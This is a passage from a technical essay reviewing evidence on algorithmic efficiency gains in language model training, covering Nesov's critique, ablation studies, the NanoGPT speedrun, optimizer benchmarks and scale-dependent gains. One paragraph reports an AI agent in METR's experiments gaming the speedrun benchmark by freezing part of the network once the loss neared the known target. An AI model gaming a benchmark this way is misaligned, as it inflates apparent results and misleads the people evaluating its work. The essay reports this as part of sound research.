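| Mixture of experts | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Compute-optimal training | 3.0 | 19 | 2.1 | No |
| Unpublished methods | 3.5 | 66 | 2.8 | Yes, if they exist |
| Better data | 2.2 | 144 | 3.5 | No |
| Hardware efficiency | 2.5 | 361 | 4.4 | No |

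One developer's progress over the same four years was a factor of either 1.6 or 4.4 a year, depending on how many rows are included.

Multiplying the gains assumes they are independent. The post's author tried to allow for overlap by estimating each gain as if OpenAI had already adopted the ones before it. The products don't exactly match the post's simulated medians, which are 170 for compute and 413 once hardware efficiency is included. Some of the distributions are lopsided, partly because the author replaced sampled gains below 1 with 1, and this pushes the simulated totals up.

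Some entries are much weaker than others. For the improved transformer, the author also read a gain of about 6 from the Mamba plot, but cut it to 2.5 because gains in small experiments often shrink in larger ones. The row for compute-optimal training depends on the constants in the scaling law. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The post replaces it with a network of 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens, which takes 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the smaller network has a predicted loss of 2.03, slightly worse than GPT-3's 2.01. Matching GPT-3 would take about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the gain would be 1.6 instead of 3.0. This would lower the rate through the "better data" row from 3.5 to 3.0 times a year.

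The post's author and Nesov disagree about whether this row belongs in the table. The author counts it, arguing that choosing a smaller network is a design change. That seems right for someone who wants to know how much cheaper GPT-3 has become. But a developer can correct the ratio of tokens to parameters only once, so the correction shouldn't be included in a rate used for extrapolation.

The row for unpublished methods is the least certain, with an 80 percent interval of 1.5 to 13. The author's main evidence was that Google's Gemini Ultra had used an estimated 4 to 5 times as much compute as GPT-4 without doing better on language tasks, which suggested that OpenAI had more efficient methods. This row matters a lot even under the strict definition, because if the secret methods exist and work on any dataset, the gain Nesov should count rises from 6-fold to 22-fold, or from 1.6 to 2.2 times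 a year.

### Would anyone notice a much larger gain?

Nesov doubts that the laboratories had any such secret. His evidence is Llama 3 405B. Meta described its training in detail and used conservative methods, yet the model came close to the best of its time. A laboratory with far better methods and similar compute should have produced models far ahead of it.

Nesov put numbers on the argument in a later exchange, after another commenter claimed that improvements since the original transformer were worth well over 1,000-fold. If Llama 3's design already had a gain of about 5-fold, a 1,000-fold gain would leave room for a further 200-fold improvement. Somebody could then have matched Llama 3 405B with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which takes about six weeks on 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips and costs around $300,000. Many teams could afford that, but he knew of no such model.

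This argument works well against a factor of 200 but much less well against a factor of 10. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* describes DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, as a frontier model and reports that it took 2.788 million chip-hours to train. Nesov's own figures for Llama 3 405B, 16,000 chips for two and a half months, come to about 29 million chip-hours. The chips were similar, so DeepSeek needed about a tenth of the chip time. Some of that saving may come from better data or better use of the hardware, but it shows that two competent developers can differ tenfold without anyone having predicted it from their published methods.

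Meta could be "conservative" and still have new techniques to use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used by Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. If Nesov's estimate of the total is about right, most of them must have had small effects. For example, 36 equal and independent improvements that together cut compute tenfold would each save only about 6 percent.

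### Gains that do not compound

In 2025 Nesov made a different objection, which applies even to improvements that were real and large when developers adopted them. Many improvements help only the models of their day, so forecasters overstate progress when they multiply yearly gains together, as they would with the price of computer chips. Nesov compares this to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next, and ten times as many pears the year after. If the farm started with equal numbers of each, it now has ten times as much fruit, not 1,000 times.

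Nesov's main example is data filtering. Suppose a developer finds a way to pick out the best tenth of a collection of web text. A small model trained on that tenth learns faster. But a run with 100 times the compute needs nearly 10 times as many tokens, and the best tenth may no longer be enough. If it isn't, the developer has to add the weaker text back and loses most of the gain. Nesov also worries that post-training that raises the benchmark scores of ever smaller models may do little for the largest ones.

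Another participant accepted the point in principle but doubted that it matters much in practice. Most known improvements have kept helping as models grew, including the transformer itself, better functions inside the layers, and compute-optimal training. The same participant pointed to cases in which Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to match one older model kept falling, sometimes by a factor of about 4 a year. Nesov replied that these cases show small new models catching up with old large ones. To push the best models further, an improvement has to work at their size and help with tasks people now care about.

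The two sides disagree mainly about data and post-training, and about how much of the measured progress comes from them. Nesov agrees that mixture of experts and the better layer functions do compound. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls this kind of gain scale-independent, meaning a method that halves the compute needed at 10^15 FLOP still halves it at 10^25. It would be hard to defend a stronger version of Nesov's view, in which nothing learned on today's models will matter for much larger ones. The transformer has remained in use through an increase in training compute of more than a hundredfold between GPT-3 and Llama 3 405B alone.

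### Capability that the loss does not show

Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* raises the possibility that better data accounts for most software progress. This fits Nesov's view that different data can make models of the same size differ enormously in competence. He gives the example of chess and Go networks with only 50 million parameters that play as well as good human players. His pessimism is about better ways to learn from a given text, so a forecaster could share it and still expect models to improve quickly.

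The definition also leaves out post-training. In late 2024, the Chinese model Yi-Lightning ranked far above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, despite being trained with a tenth of the compute. Nesov attributed much of this to better post-training and suspected that Yi-Lightning would do worse at predicting text. He may well be right, but most users care more about good answers than about text prediction.

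Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. A model that learns to solve hard mathematics problems by trial and error may get no better at predicting ordinary web pages, in which case Nesov's procedure would show no gain. Nesov himself said in 2025 that if models come to learn most of their important skills this way, perplexity will stop being a relevant measure. His number is useful for the narrower purpose of estimating how much pretraining compute a developer can save by changing the method and keeping the text.

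### From a short record to a long-run ceiling

Nesov predicts from the small gains of the past that future gains will also be small, "even in the long term." But the record is short, and it begins just after the largest known advance, the transformer. Epoch AI puts the gain from the transformer at a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. If that gain is independent of the later factor of 5 or 6, the combined gain is a factor of 50 to 300. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, that averages 1.5 to 1.9 times a year, before adding anything for mixture of experts. This is slower than Ho and colleagues' threefold annual rate, but too fast to call "near-absence."

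A few years without another advance as large as the transformer are also weak evidence that there won't be one. If such advances arrive at random, once a decade on average, the chance of seeing none in six years is e^(−0.6), or 55 percent. If there are none left to find, the chance is 100 percent. Six years without one therefore favor the view that none are left by less than 2 to 1, which shouldn't change anyone's mind very much.

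The record of progress also depends on where researchers have looked. The commenter who defended the 1,000-fold figure suspected that the large laboratories mostly search close to designs that already work, because scaling those up has improved them so reliably. AI systems that do research could search much more widely. Designs close to existing ones can still be improved too. In compute-optimal tests with models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, networks that mix several kinds of layers have beaten Transformer++.

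On the other hand, Barnett estimates that among innovations that needed significant compute to develop, the amount needed has doubled every year. That could mean that ideas that take little compute to develop are running out, as Nesov expects, or just that researchers use more compute because they have more of it. Showing that there is a ceiling would require a different argument, about how much any learner could extract from a given text with a given amount of compute. Nesov acknowledges that people learn from far less text than language models do, although he suspects that the brain does much more computation for each word.

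## How much do training methods gain when data and compute scale are held fixed?

Nesov relied on a published graph, but other researchers have tested training methods directly. They used the same text for every run and little enough compute to repeat the runs many times. In these tests, most single changes give a gain of less than a factor of 2, and several changes together give less than the product of their separate gains. The gains often shrink further when researchers tune the older method as carefully as the new one.

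### One component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and trained it on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. They changed one component at a time, trained each version with several learning rates, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached. A model with this loss is very weak and typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.5 percent.

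| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the input of each layer instead of the output | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm (a simpler normalization) | 1.09 |
| Best instead of worst of three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

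Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a manageable range. AdamW is the standard optimizer, the procedure that uses the calculated errors to adjust the parameters. Its gain is one of the less certain in the table because plain gradient descent is very sensitive to its settings. Gundlach and colleagues cite other work in which the right settings nearly closed the gap with AdamW.

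### Why the gains overlap

If these gains were independent, they would multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by reverting four components at once: the normalization, the encoding of token order, the activation function and the learning-rate schedule. The resulting "retro" network is close to the 2017 transformer. The four separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern network's measured gain over the retro one was only 1.33.

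The same pattern appears over a longer period. Before the transformer, the leading design for language models was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that a modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM. The measured factor was 7.9, and the switch from the LSTM to the early transformer accounts for a factor of about 6.

They offer a hypothesis to explain this, using an analogy with cars. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the modern car doesn't suit it. Measuring progress in engines this way would overestimate it, and the same would happen with brakes and gearboxes. Similarly, AdamW's predecessor Adam helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

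Overlap is a problem for any estimate that multiplies separate gains, such as the table for retraining GPT-3, but its size is much less certain than its existence. Gundlach and colleagues got the figures of 1.33 and 7.9 by fitting curves to models of many sizes. When they used individual training runs instead, the gains were 2.7 and 5.9, so the changes since 2017 might overlap almost completely or only a little.

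A gain of 1.33 to 2.7 times over the six years to 2023 is only 1.05 to 1.2 times a year. This is even less than Nesov found, although GPT-3 already normalized the input of each layer, which was the most valuable change in the table. Gu and Dao's largest models used about 100,000 times more compute, and some of the components may help more at that scale. Their baseline's learning rate is another likely reason for the difference.

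### The NanoGPT speedrun

Component tests cover only the changes researchers choose to include, whereas the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, allows almost any change. It began with Andrej Karpathy's code for training the smallest version (124 million parameters) of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. His code took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 chips to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Contestants must reach the same loss on the same text with the same chips as fast as they can. They may redesign the network, but only about 124 million parameters may be active on each token.

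Training time fell quickly in the early records. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists a better learning rate and rotary encoding, which cut it to 31.4 minutes, and a new optimizer called Muon, which cut it to 24.9. The tenth record was 7.8 minutes. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the time was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start.

METR also cites analyses by Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill, who both put the yearly gain in FLOP efficiency at 1.6 to 1.7 times. Gundlach's 2026 analysis averages a roughly 30-fold reduction in FLOP over the seven years since GPT-2. Averaging it over the two years of the speedrun competition would give more than 5 times a year, but would credit contestants with all the published research they drew on. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or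 software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques for 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun for only 1.6.

Almost all of the saving came from using fewer operations. Gundlach estimates that everything else, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. That estimate is rough, because he had AI models work out the FLOP from the competition's records. A software upgrade and lower-precision arithmetic account for a factor of 1.15 in the first ten records, which is more than the estimated total, so later records may have used the chips less efficiently.

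Gundlach points out that the speedrun's average gain of 1.6 times a year is very close to the 1.58 that his group's experiments imply for small models between 2012 and 2023. The match is partly a coincidence, because the 1.58 figure includes the switch to the transformer and the speedrun's doesn't. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.8 times.

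He suspects that some of this difference comes from tuning to the benchmark and from tricks that don't scale. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the innovations probably won't work on larger models. Still, the gains look only slightly smaller when contestants' methods are used to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Two Chinese developers used Muon, the most prominent invention from the speedrun, to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which were frontier-scale models.

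In METR's experiments, one AI agent tuned its training method to the benchmark by freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which saves time only if the target is known in advance. The competition's maintainer reviewed the agents' work and rejected this change as brittle.

### What another 1 percent costs

If generic improvements were running out, each further gain should take more work than the last. In July 2026, METR tried to measure how much work the gains take. Two leading contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six records, which together improved the training time by 9.8 percent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and scaled its estimates up to match the contributors' estimates. This gave about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1 percent improvement. At that rate, halving the training time takes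 about 1,100 hours, or a little over half a working year for one person.

The cost was much lower until around the nineteenth record, in January 2025, at about $200 per 1 percent improvement. METR attributes this to borrowed ideas, which other people had already done most of the work to develop. An invented idea took about eight times as much effort per 1 percent as a borrowed one. But the cost hardly changed while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

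METR relates this to a standard model of research:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

A is efficiency, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β were 1, doubling efficiency would double the effort needed for the next 1 percent gain. That effort stayed about the same, so β is close to zero over this range.

METR doubts that the effort per record would stay flat over a wider range, and the evidence that it has been flat is thin. The AI model estimated effort mainly from the finished code and may not have been able to detect a rising trend. It estimated 7 hours for a record whose author reported 40. The estimates also leave out much of the thinking between records, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year, while METR's total for all contributors is 1,650 hours. Even if effort per record was flat, that doesn't show that ideas are as plentiful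 as before. The contributors said that good ideas were getting harder to find, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate.

Progress was also uneven. According to a contributor's account, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. From January 2025 to April 2026, training time fell by 57 percent, or a factor of about 2 per year. METR thinks most of these later contributions were original, which is some evidence against the view that only a few generic improvements exist, at least for small models. None of the later improvements exceeded 8 percent, though, so the progress came from many small changes.

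AI agents have mostly found small changes too. When METR let them spend up to $10,000 per attempt, the two best models gained 1 to 1.5 percent. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents made about 10,000 runs on a separate track that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. They cut the number of training steps by 2 percent, from 2,990 to 2,930.

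### New optimizers against a tuned baseline

Optimizers are a good test of the strict definition, because a researcher can replace one without changing the network or the text. Despite collections of speed-ups such as Composer, the field long had no agreed way to tell which methods were better. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argued that this had stalled progress and introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark with fixed models, data and hardware. Entrants can change how the parameters update and how the data is selected and batched, but not the network. Their methods must also work on altered versions of the tasks, which discourages tuning to the benchmark.

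*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups in clock time, not FLOP, from the first competition, which drew 18 entries. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, cut training time by an average of 28 percent across eight tasks compared with a tuned relative of AdamW, making it about 1.4 times as fast. In a second contest, which allowed no tuning for individual tasks, only one entry beat the baseline, and it was 8 percent faster.

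Papers proposing new optimizers for language models have often claimed gains of 1.4 to 2 over AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of these alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change improved the loss much, and used the results from smaller models to predict good settings for the largest. They then calculated how many times as much text AdamW would need to match each alternative's final loss. No alternative had a gain of more than about 1.4, and at 1.2 billion parameters the largest gain was only about 1.1.

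Much of the claimed advantage came from a weak baseline. Many of the earlier papers used AdamW with GPT-3's settings, and Wen and colleagues found that a better learning rate alone could make this baseline up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. If tuning also gives a factor of 2 for Gu and Dao's older transformer, Nesov's factor of 5 or 6 falls to about 3, though the correction could be smaller for the larger models in the graph.

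### Do the gains shrink with size?

The fastest optimizers in these tests all treat the parameters as matrices instead of separate numbers. Muon, for example, takes the averaged gradient of a weight matrix, which measures how the loss would change with each parameter, and factors it as UΣVᵀ. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the strength of the update in each direction. Muon drops Σ and uses UVᵀ, so that a few strong directions don't dominate the step.

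Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. If that were true of most new optimizers, large developers would gain nothing from them. But Qiu, Chen and colleagues found that Muon and two similar optimizers kept a nearly 1.4-fold gain from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters (*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, 2025). They set the learning rate and the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters during training) by rules derived for each optimizer. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

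Small mistakes in these settings matter because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that if the scaling exponent is 0.05, a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to a 40 percent difference in compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore hide the whole advantage of a better optimizer, or make an optimizer look better when it isn't.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the pessimistic study by some of the same researchers, also found larger gains. The team kept the overall size of each weight matrix constant during training instead of relying on weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version of Muon had a gain of 1.2 to 1.3 over AdamW, compared with about 1.1 for the ordinary version. At 8 billion parameters, its loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. Under the corrected scaling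 law of Hoffmann and colleagues, that equals roughly a doubling of compute, which is suspiciously large next to the other results. The team chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

Tuning can reverse how a method's gain appears to change with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) tested a variant of Muon that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. The variant's gain was 1.52 with shared settings but only 1.03 when each method was tuned separately. As the models grew from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters, the variant's lead in loss shrank by about a third under shared settings but grew by about 40 percent after tuning. The evidence for that growth comes from only three model sizes, two of them with a single run per setting, and even the largest model was tiny. But the result shows that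 a shrinking gain in an untuned comparison is weak evidence that a method fails at scale.

Comparing optimizers by clock time can also change the result. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), AdamW beat Muon by this measure on two language models because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. Wen and colleagues cite work that reduces the extra computation to less than 10 percent with better code. For training at scale, a gain of 1.1 to 1.4 times seems the best summary of these comparisons. A single improvement of that size is useful but far smaller than a threefold gain every year.

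### What small tests miss

A test at a fixed, small scale can't detect a method that helps only with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may make small models worse and large ones better, in which case researchers would probably discard them after the first experiment. Mixture of experts is hard to judge in a tiny network because the system that chooses which parameters to use is difficult to set up and balance at that size. The speedrun has the same limitation, and its fixed loss target makes the problem worse, because contestants need less compute to reach 3.28 as methods improve. They now tune their methods for runs with about a thirtieth of the original compute, while the largest developers keep using more compute.

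Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, even after adding other researchers' estimates for mixture of experts, better datasets and better tokenization. Ho and colleagues had calculated a 22,000-fold gain.

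## How do compute scale and the choice of baseline change the measured rate?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that their small-scale gains fall short of the 22,000-fold total because some methods help more as training runs get larger. If they are right, comparing ever larger models with the same old baseline will show steady progress even in years when nobody invents a new method.

### A gain that grows without new methods

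Start with the reducible loss, which is what remains after subtracting the irreducible loss. Suppose it is aC^(−α) for an old method with compute C, and bC^(−α′) for a new method. The constants a and b set the height of the two curves, and the exponents α and α′ set how fast they fall. If the old method has a budget of C, the new method reaches the same loss with a smaller amount, C_new, where

bC_new^(−α′) = aC^(−α)

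Solving for C_new and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C/C_new = (a/b)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If α′ is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. If α/α′ = 0.7, the gain is proportional to C^0.3, so it doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that pace, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.3, or about 1.5, each year and is about 70 times as large after ten years, even though neither method has changed.

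In this formula, C is the old method's budget, but developers train with the new method and know only its budget. If C is instead the new method's budget, the gain is (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(α′/α − 1). With the same exponent values as before, the gain grows by a factor of 1.8 a year instead of 1.5. The two ways of measuring a gain that Anson Ho distinguished therefore agree only when α and α′ are equal.

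### LSTMs against Transformers

To test whether the exponents differ, Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs at many sizes: LSTMs, the leading design before the transformer; a modern transformer; and a "retro" transformer with four later improvements removed. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. All trained on the same web text, with 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual ratio, so that no run would stop before it reached the best loss for its compute. For each design, the group tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and fitted a rule for setting the learning rate at any size. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, a tiny amount of compute by current standards.

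They then fitted a line to the best results above 10^16 FLOP. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The gain from switching to the transformer therefore looks like it grows with scale. The gain from later improvements looks nearly independent of scale. Even if the small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, it would only about double the modern transformer's advantage over the retro one by 10^22 FLOP.

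The factor of 29 is probably already an extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOP, but the fitted line for LSTMs reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

### Extending the lines to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the trend for notable models stood in 2023. That is about 100,000 times the compute of their largest runs. They added a calculation for the correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling and an estimate from the literature for mixture of experts:

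| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan-style transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and other scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues calculated. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. They spread their gain over the eleven years from 2012, which gives 2.1 times a year. Over the nine years that Ho and colleagues' total covers, the same gain would be 2.5 times a year.

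The first two rows multiply to about 1,300. If that is right, an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match an early transformer design trained well with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The published fits give a similar ratio, about 1,400, when the transformer has the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but only about 230 when the LSTM has that budget. The ratio can therefore change sixfold depending on which of the two has the budget, even when the curves and the amount of compute are fixed.

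The choice of compute scale matters just as much. Meta's Llama 3 405B used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and at that scale the same lines would put the early transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 20,000-fold. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the methods in their account together gave only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to ten years of Moore's law.

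### Correcting a recipe

The 3.7 in the table comes from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger network, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27. Later researchers traced this advice to the small models Kaplan and colleagues used, the parameters they left out of their count, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

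Under Kaplan's rule, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would be used to train a network of about 50 billion parameters on only 43 billion tokens. To get the gain, Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's scaling law to calculate the loss this would produce and the least compute that would reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and tokens. The gain is almost exactly 1 at 10^19 FLOP, because the two rules nearly agree there. It is 1.2 at 10^20, and their formula gives about 18 at 10^24.

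This gain grows because Kaplan's rule moves further from the best split as budgets increase. It doesn't come from a different exponent in the scaling law. Between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer whose compute grows 4.1 times a year would measure progress of about 1.7 times a year against Kaplan's rule just by continuing to follow the corrected rule.

Gundlach and colleagues used the original constants of Hoffmann's law. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is about 2.4 instead of 3.7. The total of 3,360 would stay the same, because the share attributed to the transformer would rise to compensate. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and don't present the calculation as evidence of what caused past progress.

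### How far to trust the extrapolation

A small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the gain over five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25 percent wider or narrower. When they kept the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed and tilted the lines around that point, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range, which still spans a factor of more than 70, is more sensible because changing the exponent alone also changes the predicted losses in the region where the group has measurements.

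The total has also changed between versions of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the ICML 2026 conference gives 6,930, and Forethought quotes 21,400 for 2017 to 2025 from the first version. The earlier figures seem to explain Ho's total much better than the current one does.

The statistical error of the fits is small, at most 0.001 in any exponent, and the group worries more about tuning. Their transformer exponent agrees with one careful earlier study, which found 0.092 to 0.106, although Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with different text and a different tokenizer. For LSTMs, the group found hardly any published work on scaling to compare with. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and a similar effort might have improved the LSTM's exponent too.

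The choice of LSTM could also matter. The group used a single layer and left out later variants of the design. A two-layer version, which they also tested, was worse at every size and had a lower exponent, so using it would have widened the gap. But the design that works best with ten million parameters isn't necessarily the one a developer would choose with ten billion. The training settings may also have hurt the LSTM, because its error calculation went back only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer worked on passages of 128. However, 128 tokens is very short for a transformer, which may do better relative to an LSTM on longer passages.

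Assumptions about irreducible loss matter less. Varying the assumed value from 1.6 to 2.2 had relatively little effect on the exponents or the total. The share of the total due to scale-dependent changes was more robust than the total itself, and stayed above half on a logarithmic scale in all these tests.

Earlier research is divided on whether a new design can change the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, and others that found little difference between designs. Their own experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grew over the range they tested, but much weaker evidence that it reached the hundreds or thousands by 2023.

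### The same models, 63 percent or zero

Scale-dependent gains also make the rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models that all use the same modern transformer with mixture of experts, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. It does not grow relative to dense transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, because the group assumes that mixture of experts gives the same twofold gain at every scale.

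Both rates are correct because they describe the same yearly improvement in loss, measured against different baselines. Actual compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. Effective compute, counted as the compute an LSTM would need, grows by a factor of 4.1 × 1.63, or 6.7. But an LSTM gains less from extra compute, with a scaling exponent of 0.067 compared with about 0.09 for the transformer. As a result, a 6.7-fold increase for the LSTM lowers the reducible loss by about 12 percent, as does a 4.1-fold increase for the transformer.

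Mixing the units produces wrong forecasts. Someone who adds the 63 percent from a comparison with LSTMs to the growth of compute in a transformer's scaling law will predict that the reducible loss falls by about 16 percent a year, when it actually falls by 12 percent. This counts the transformer's advantage over the LSTM twice, because the transformer's steeper curve already includes it.

The time trend in Ho's scaling law may have a related error. Early models in the data were mostly small and used older designs, while later ones were mostly large transformers. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, and compute grows steadily with time, a formula that allows only for a steady yearly gain will count the growing advantage as part of that gain. The data can't rule this out, because versions of the formula with changing exponents fitted almost as well.

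A zero rate against a recent baseline means only that this series of models contains no new method, so it doesn't imply that progress will stop. A high rate against LSTMs also isn't evidence that the next model will use compute more efficiently than the current one.

### Earlier attempts to sort methods by scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed that the largest advances depend on compute. They called a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent, with a gain of 20 to 50, and the rotary encoding of token order as compute-independent, with a gain of 1.7.

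The range for the transformer comes from the translation results in the paper that introduced it. A small transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did about as well as an older system trained with 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 23 times as much. A larger transformer matched an ensemble that had used 52 times as much compute. An ensemble combines several models, so some of the 52-fold gap comes from training several models instead of one.

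The estimated gain from mixture of experts is 7- to 11-fold. The upper end is the ratio of chip time between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek also used lower-precision arithmetic and a more compact attention mechanism, probably trained on different data, and had less powerful chips. The lower end has better evidence, from Google's Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times as fast as a dense model using the same compute per token.

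Sanderson and colleagues then tested several methods on networks of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps it needed to reach the baseline's final loss:

| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
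| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

They regard these results as support for their classification. The last two methods did become less harmful in the larger network, as the classification predicts. But the combined gain from the methods classified as scale-independent fell by almost half when the network doubled in size. If the gain kept shrinking as networks grew, these methods would be scale-dependent too. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and 50,000 steps is only about a twelfth of a full training run.

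Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. In the larger network, sparse attention ended with a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the baseline. A method that ends with a lower loss must have reached the baseline's loss earlier, so by the paper's definition its gain should be above 1, not 0.96. The table is therefore weak evidence for either side. The LSTM experiments are a much better test because they cover a dozen or more sizes per design.

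### Is mixture of experts worth 2 times or 7?

The 0 percent result depends on the assumption that mixture of experts gives the same gain at every scale. In this design, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test mixture of experts themselves. They took the factor of 2 from several published comparisons and left a proper study to future work.

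At first, researchers thought the gain from routing shrank as models grew. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) compared 168 models at six sizes, with up to 512 experts per layer. Routing helped at every size, but helped larger models less. However, every model was trained on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* that this fixed amount of text produced the result. A mixture of experts needs longer training than a dense model, so a large one does badly if training stops too early. They varied the amount of text and split the experts into smaller ones. With the best settings for both designs, their fitted formula gives a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a more than 40-fold gain beyond 10^25.

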